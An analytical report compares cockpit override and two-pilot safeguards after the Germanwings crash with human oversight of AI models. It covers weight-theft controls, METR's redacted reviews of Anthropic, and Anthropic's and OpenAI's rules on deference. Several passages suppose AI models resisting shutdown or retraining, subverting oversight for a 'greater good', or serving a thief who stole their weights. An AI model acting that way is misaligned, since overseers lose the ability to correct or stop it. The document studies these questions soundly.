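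Under two-party authorisation, the system refuses an engineer's request to copy the weights until a second authorised person approves it. This is stronger in one respect than the two-person rule in a cockpit, where a pilot can push the nose down while a flight attendant watches. Kammüller and Kerber had to assume that a second person would stop an insider. Software can enforce that assumption, provided no single administrator can switch off the check.

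Requiring a second person's approval only helps if that person is willing and able to refuse. If an approver looks closely at one request in ten and accepts the rest unread, the control stops at most about 10% of malicious requests. It stops fewer if the approver reports to the person asking or is part of the plan. In *Control & Computer Security*, a talk on insider threats, retired FBI agent Kelly (2025) adds vetting before hiring and monitoring afterwards.

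Requiring a second person can also cause a lockout. An engineer who discovers a theft of model weights at night may be unable to act until a colleague answers the phone. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights but letting one person cut off access to them.

People can misuse a model without access to its weights. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. For this safeguard, Anthropic treated all of them as trusted insiders.

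A company can instead restrict a model to very few people. The Next Web also mentions an internal Anthropic model, called Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. A smaller group is less likely to include someone who would misuse the model. If one person in 10,000 would do so (an invented figure), a group of 50,000 would contain about five such people, while a group of 20 would have about a 0.2% chance of containing one.

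But a small group with sole use of a powerful model could do more damage, for instance by attacking computer systems whose defenders have no comparable model. Fewer colleagues would also be able to notice. Two-party authorisation offers little protection if both parties belong to that group. Ortega's reporting rules would not cover a model used only internally, since they apply after public release. He notes, though, that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use.

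### What METR saw and what it could publish

Secrecy that keeps information from competitors can also keep it from the people responsible for oversight. In October and November 2026, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published three documents about Anthropic that show how this happens.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

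They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, a careful reader of the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

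METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

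Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

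METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more harmful, because researchers who might interpret the evidence differently can't see it.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had again seen a private version of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested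 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The security case for secrecy is serious. Details of how AI speeds up AI research could help competitors with weaker safeguards, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear technology. Qi and colleagues recount that American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because sharing information about security could expose weaknesses in their own systems. But information that would help competitors is also commercially valuable, so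 when a company redacts it, the public cannot tell whether the company is reducing danger or protecting its business.

Secrecy also does more harm on some subjects than on others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version leaves out. Research speed is harder to report publicly, because the best evidence about why a company is moving faster may also show its rivals how to do the same.

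### Outside reviewers and protected staff

Letting vetted reviewers see what the public cannot is a reasonable compromise. Airlines similarly keep their emergency access codes secret but let accident investigators examine and explain how the lock works.

The captain of Flight 9525 at least knew that the door was locked, but readers of a redacted report may not know that anything is missing. METR's right to disclose redactions solves that problem. METR was not fully independent, however. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models and relied on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Ortega proposes giving a government agency a legal right to investigate after an incident, including extensive testing of the model and some access to its internal workings.

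Employees may notice a problem long before an outsider does. The Germanwings case shows why they need a clear way to report it. The co-pilot's doctors had no clear guidelines on when to break medical confidentiality, and an AI researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement can face a similar dilemma.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of these employees. Developers of the most powerful models may not retaliate against staff who tell the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give staff a way to report anonymously within the company.

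The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover reports of a dangerous but legal practice. The act's protection also excludes contractors, such as many people who work on feedback platforms. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they cover contractors.

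### Copying, time and the power to refuse

A thief can copy model weights, and the company cannot then recall them, whereas a crew can close a cockpit door that has stayed open too long. This is a reason to guard weights even more strictly than a cockpit. An overseer, however, doesn't need a copy of the weights. A reviewer can test a model and read its logs on the developer's own computers, whereas the Germanwings captain had to get into the cockpit to save the aircraft. An AI company can therefore give an overseer access with less risk of letting in a thief than an airline would take by handing out cockpit keys.

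The two cases also run on different timescales. Flight 9525 crashed about ten minutes after the descent began. METR's November assessment took over eleven weeks, and its review of the risks from the 15 July models appeared 113 days after that date. If Anthropic were improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in more than seven months. Outside review can correct a company's account of its risks and influence what it does next, but it cannot interrupt a theft that is under way. Only the company's own staff and automatic controls are likely to be fast enough.

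METR also lacks the power that makes a second approver useful, because it can publish an unfavourable conclusion but cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. A company could give an outside body that power by requiring the body's consent before a release. That body could then block a harmful release, but also an urgent repair.

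## Who can override whom in cockpits and AI models

Within weeks of the Germanwings crash, people in aviation proposed letting someone outside the cockpit overrule a pilot. On 15 April 2015 Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, head of the German air traffic control agency, urged the industry to develop a way for ground staff to take over an airliner and land it in an emergency. *German air controllers urge remote control of planes after crash* (Huebner and Bryan, 2015) reports that he did not expect this before the next decade. He argued that drones already flew this way, but he also warned that the technology was complex and would need certification (Bloomberg, 2015).

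To take control from a pilot, ground staff would have to follow every flight from beginning to end. Bill Waldock, a professor of safety science, told Scientific American in *Can Airlines Protect Passengers from Malfunctions and Misuse?* that satellites could track the flights, but that equipping the world's airliners would be expensive, with 7,000 to 10,000 aircraft in the air at any time. The aircraft would also need controls that let ground staff override the pilot, and someone would have to decide when to use them.

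Waldock thought the biggest obstacle to remote control was the fear that attackers would use it themselves. The German pilots' union made the same objection. NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, also asked who would be accountable for a takeover and under what conditions it would happen, given that only the pilots have all the facts.

Missing facts are a serious problem even without an attacker. According to Leeham News' *Remote control of airliners a bad idea*, outsiders could not tell for hours after the crash whether the crew had been handling an emergency, had lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, or had done something else. A pilot on the ground would have had eight to ten minutes to decide. The captain was in the cabin and knew that the co-pilot would not let him in, so he could have told the ground what was happening, but he would have needed a way to contact them and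 prove who he was.

### Automation on board

An override that works entirely on board gives attackers no radio link to exploit. In 2003 Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, was developing "soft walls", software that would keep aircraft out of restricted airspace around likely terrorist targets. If a pilot banked towards a forbidden zone, the aircraft would resist gently at first, then strongly enough to override the pilot. The zones would be stored on board, so nobody could change them by hacking a ground station. Lee said in Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003) that pilots were "openly hostile" to the idea.

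Soft walls around cities would not have stopped a descent into a mountain. Designers could add walls around high ground, but they would have to leave gaps for airports and for a pilot who must land a crippled aircraft wherever possible, as Chesley Sullenberger did on the Hudson River.

Boeing described a much broader override in a European patent, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*. Once engaged, this autopilot could not be switched off by anyone on board. It would disconnect the pilots' controls, draw power from a supply that nobody on board could reach, and fly the plane to a landing site. Boeing's inventors worried that hijackers could pressure pilots into opening a reinforced door, so they wanted to leave the pilots with no control to hand over.

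Pilots, ground staff or a sensor that detected heavy pounding on the cockpit door could engage the system. On Flight 9525, the first violent blow came 96 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was roughly 5,600 feet above the crash site. The sensor might have taken control from the co-pilot then, even though its inventors had hijackers in mind. It would work whichever side of the door the danger was on, because nobody on board could fly the aircraft afterwards. But a passenger could then divert a flight by hitting the door, and pilots could not take over if the autopilot failed. Waldock described how the crew of a Qantas A380 had to shut down automated systems and fly by hand after an engine exploded.

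Emergency Autoland, already in use on small aircraft, leaves the pilot in charge. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts by itself if it detects erratic flying and the pilot does not respond. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (2024) describes a delay of up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, or two minutes after automatic activation. A pilot can cancel the landing at any time, so the system, like the emergency code on the cockpit door, does not help against a pilot who refuses it.

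Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. But the aircraft's automatic radio messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated, and Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* repeated this before a correction appeared. If ground staff had been able to take over the aircraft, they would have received the same wrong information.

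### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, whose conclusions are their own. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared this arrangement with ordinary two-pilot flying in scenarios such as an engine failure, a fire or a sick passenger. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

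They could not find an adequate replacement for a colleague who notices that something is wrong. In an older simulation study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation in the other pilot, 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as reliable as a colleague. Software can check for illogical inputs, but a pilot may not need to touch anything for long periods of the cruise. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would then discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, five times the average in the simulation.

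The sleeping pilot might also need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert after waking. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. In another, a pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

Rutten and colleagues considered bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but not a pilot who means to crash the aircraft. This is a serious omission, because their experiments assumed that one pilot would be away for 150 minutes at a time, and the Germanwings co-pilot needed about ten minutes to crash the plane. Software that checks for illogical inputs might have reacted as soon as he selected an altitude of 100 feet over the Alps, but it could have prevented the crash only if it could also override him.

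The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Manufacturers had not given them details of the planned systems, so the conclusion reflects a lack of evidence and does not rule out the idea.

Flying with only one pilot on board is harder still. The companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American records from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Another 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. To be as safe as an aircraft with two pilots, a single-pilot aircraft would have to be able to fly and land almost entirely by itself. An operator on the ground could stand in for the second pilot, but this would bring back the problem of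 securing the radio link.

### A simple model of the final say

These proposals differ mainly in who has the final say. The following model is this report's own. Let a be the chance that the party inside is harmful, and D the damage it would then do. Let b and E be the same quantities for the party outside. The expected loss is a × D if the inside party has the final say and b × E if the outside party has it. Moving the final say outside replaces the first risk with the second, so it helps only if b × E is smaller than a × D.

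Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a billion flights, 20 pilots each try to crash an aircraft carrying 150 people. If pilots have the final say, all 20 succeed and 3,000 people die. Now suppose that ground staff can always overrule pilots, but that attackers break into the ground system four times and crash 50 aircraft each time. The pilots' attempts all fail, but 30,000 people die. The attackers succeed less often than the pilots did, but each attack kills 50 times as many people because one ground system can control many aircraft.

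Designers can change these figures without handing either side complete control:

| Arrangement | Deaths caused by pilots | Deaths caused through the ground system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot has the final say | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Ground has the final say | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Ground acts after a delay, and the pilot can cancel | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Ground acts after a delay, and a second centre can cancel | 300 | 15,000 | 15,300 |
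| Ground needs a second centre's approval | 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Ground can only order a safe altitude and a landing at a stored airport | 750 | 300 | 1,050 |

A delay during which the pilot can cancel returns the final say to the pilot, so it helps only with incapacitation, which the table leaves out. If a second centre can cancel instead, it is assumed to stop half the attacks, but the delay is assumed to make 2 of the 20 rescues too late. Requiring the second centre's approval works better because an attacker has to deceive or break into both centres, which is assumed to happen in one attack out of 20. In the last row, attackers cannot choose the flight path, so they are assumed to be able to crash only 1% of the aircraft they seize, while 5 of the 20 pilots are assumed to find another way to crash.

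The model also leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose the two centres wrongly agreed to take over 100 aircraft from crews who were handling real emergencies, and 10 of those aircraft crashed. The total for that arrangement would rise from 1,800 to 3,300, making it worse than leaving the pilot in charge.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

In this report's comparison with AI, the model is the party inside, and the people who can correct it, retrain it or shut it down are the party outside. Developers train models to resist manipulation, for instance by a user who pretends to work for the developer. But a model that distrusts every claim of authority might also resist a genuine correction. The risk grows as models gain access to computer systems, because they could then act to prevent a shutdown as well as argue against it.

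Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which contains its rules for them. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products with it) and users. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss this order as the "principal hierarchy". Anthropic generally receives the most trust, but Claude may refuse even Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants Claude's first priority for now to be not undermining human oversight, ahead of ethics.

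These two rules are compatible because refusing to help is different from resisting control. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that an employee is training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even in these cases, Claude should not resist shutdown.

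OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order of authority is root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the higher level prevails. Root rules are the part of the company's published Model Spec that no message in a conversation can override. System instructions come from OpenAI, developer instructions come from businesses that use its models, and guidelines are defaults that others can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company does not want models to choose whom to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

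OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that a model should have no goals beyond those its instructions imply, and in particular should not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown. So neither company permits its models to resist being stopped.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ more on theft. A thief who runs a stolen model can write the system and developer messages, and ranking those messages does not show that the thief has no right to send them. The Model Spec's root rules would still forbid the most dangerous kinds of help, but the model might do ordinary work for the thief. None of the changes to the Model Spec that OpenAI listed between September 2025 and August 2026 concerns stolen weights. Anthropic's rule covers theft, but only if Claude can recognise it. A thief could also retrain Claude to be obedient, and Claude is not supposed to resist that, so the main protection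 has to be keeping the weights secure.

Both companies are describing intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its models did not yet fully follow it.

### When the overseers may be harmful

Anthropic argues for deference on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably check an AI model's values. Training may have left a flaw that neither the developer nor the model can detect, and a model with bad values might be just as confident in its judgement as one with good values. Anthropic accepts that a model which never resists will sometimes give way when resistance would have been right, but considers this less serious than the danger of models that resist whenever they think they should.

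In the model above, the chance a is unknown for an AI, and the damage D could be very large. The Germanwings co-pilot endangered one aircraft, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same weights and so may share the same flaw. This is a strong reason to let people stop an AI from outside.

But the people in charge of a model also control many copies at once, so E could be just as large. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that whoever is at the top level can change the rules for everyone below. A model that obeyed its developer completely would give a malicious executive, or a thief with the executive's credentials, the same power over every copy.

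Anthropic's distinction between refusing and resisting works like the limited override in the table. A harmful overseer can stop Claude, but cannot simply order it to help with serious wrongdoing. This is a reasonable compromise, because stopping a model usually does less damage than misusing it. There are exceptions, such as when an attacker stops a model that watches for cyberattacks. The compromise also weakens if the overseer has time to retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

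People therefore have to check the overseers as well. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, suggests that Anthropic promise to always consult two parties before changing its rules: Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, and the latest Claude Opus model. If Anthropic overruled either, it would say so publicly. This would give neither a veto, but it would make a harmful change harder to hide.

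People also disagree about which approach makes resistance less likely. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* discussed the argument that training long-term goals into Claude could lead it to subvert oversight for the greater good, while a model that only follows the day's instructions would have less reason to do so. The commenter replied that Claude and OpenAI's models would probably both end up with long-term goals, Claude through training and OpenAI's models through their instructions. Neither side offered experimental evidence.

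### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer may also see the developer's influence over a model as a threat. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

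The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that a federal court in California had ruled very differently in August on a parallel designation under another law. That court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

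The government's concern makes sense if the armed forces are compared to the people inside the cockpit. A supplier that could change or disable a model during a military operation would have a remote override, and so would anyone who infiltrated the supplier. Anthropic is concerned about harm by the customer. If the armed forces alone decide how to use the model, outsiders have no direct way to stop an unlawful or reckless use.

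Promises about use are different from technical control, however. A customer could agree not to use a model for surveillance without giving the developer a way to shut the model off. The developer's earlier choices would still affect a model that a customer runs on its own isolated computers, because training has already shaped what the model will refuse.

Giving a customer its own copy of a model removes the developer's ability to help. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw after delivery, it could not repair the customer's copy. It also could not see signs of misuse or cut off an insider who had taken over an account. The customer's own staff would have to find and fix such problems, probably with less knowledge of how the model works.

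One compromise would let the developer send warnings and offer repairs, while the customer tests each change and decides whether to install it. This would protect the customer from a sudden shutdown or a malicious update, but it wouldn't stop a customer who is causing harm. In that case, someone independent of both, such as a court or an inspector with access to the system's logs, would need the power to order the system shut down.
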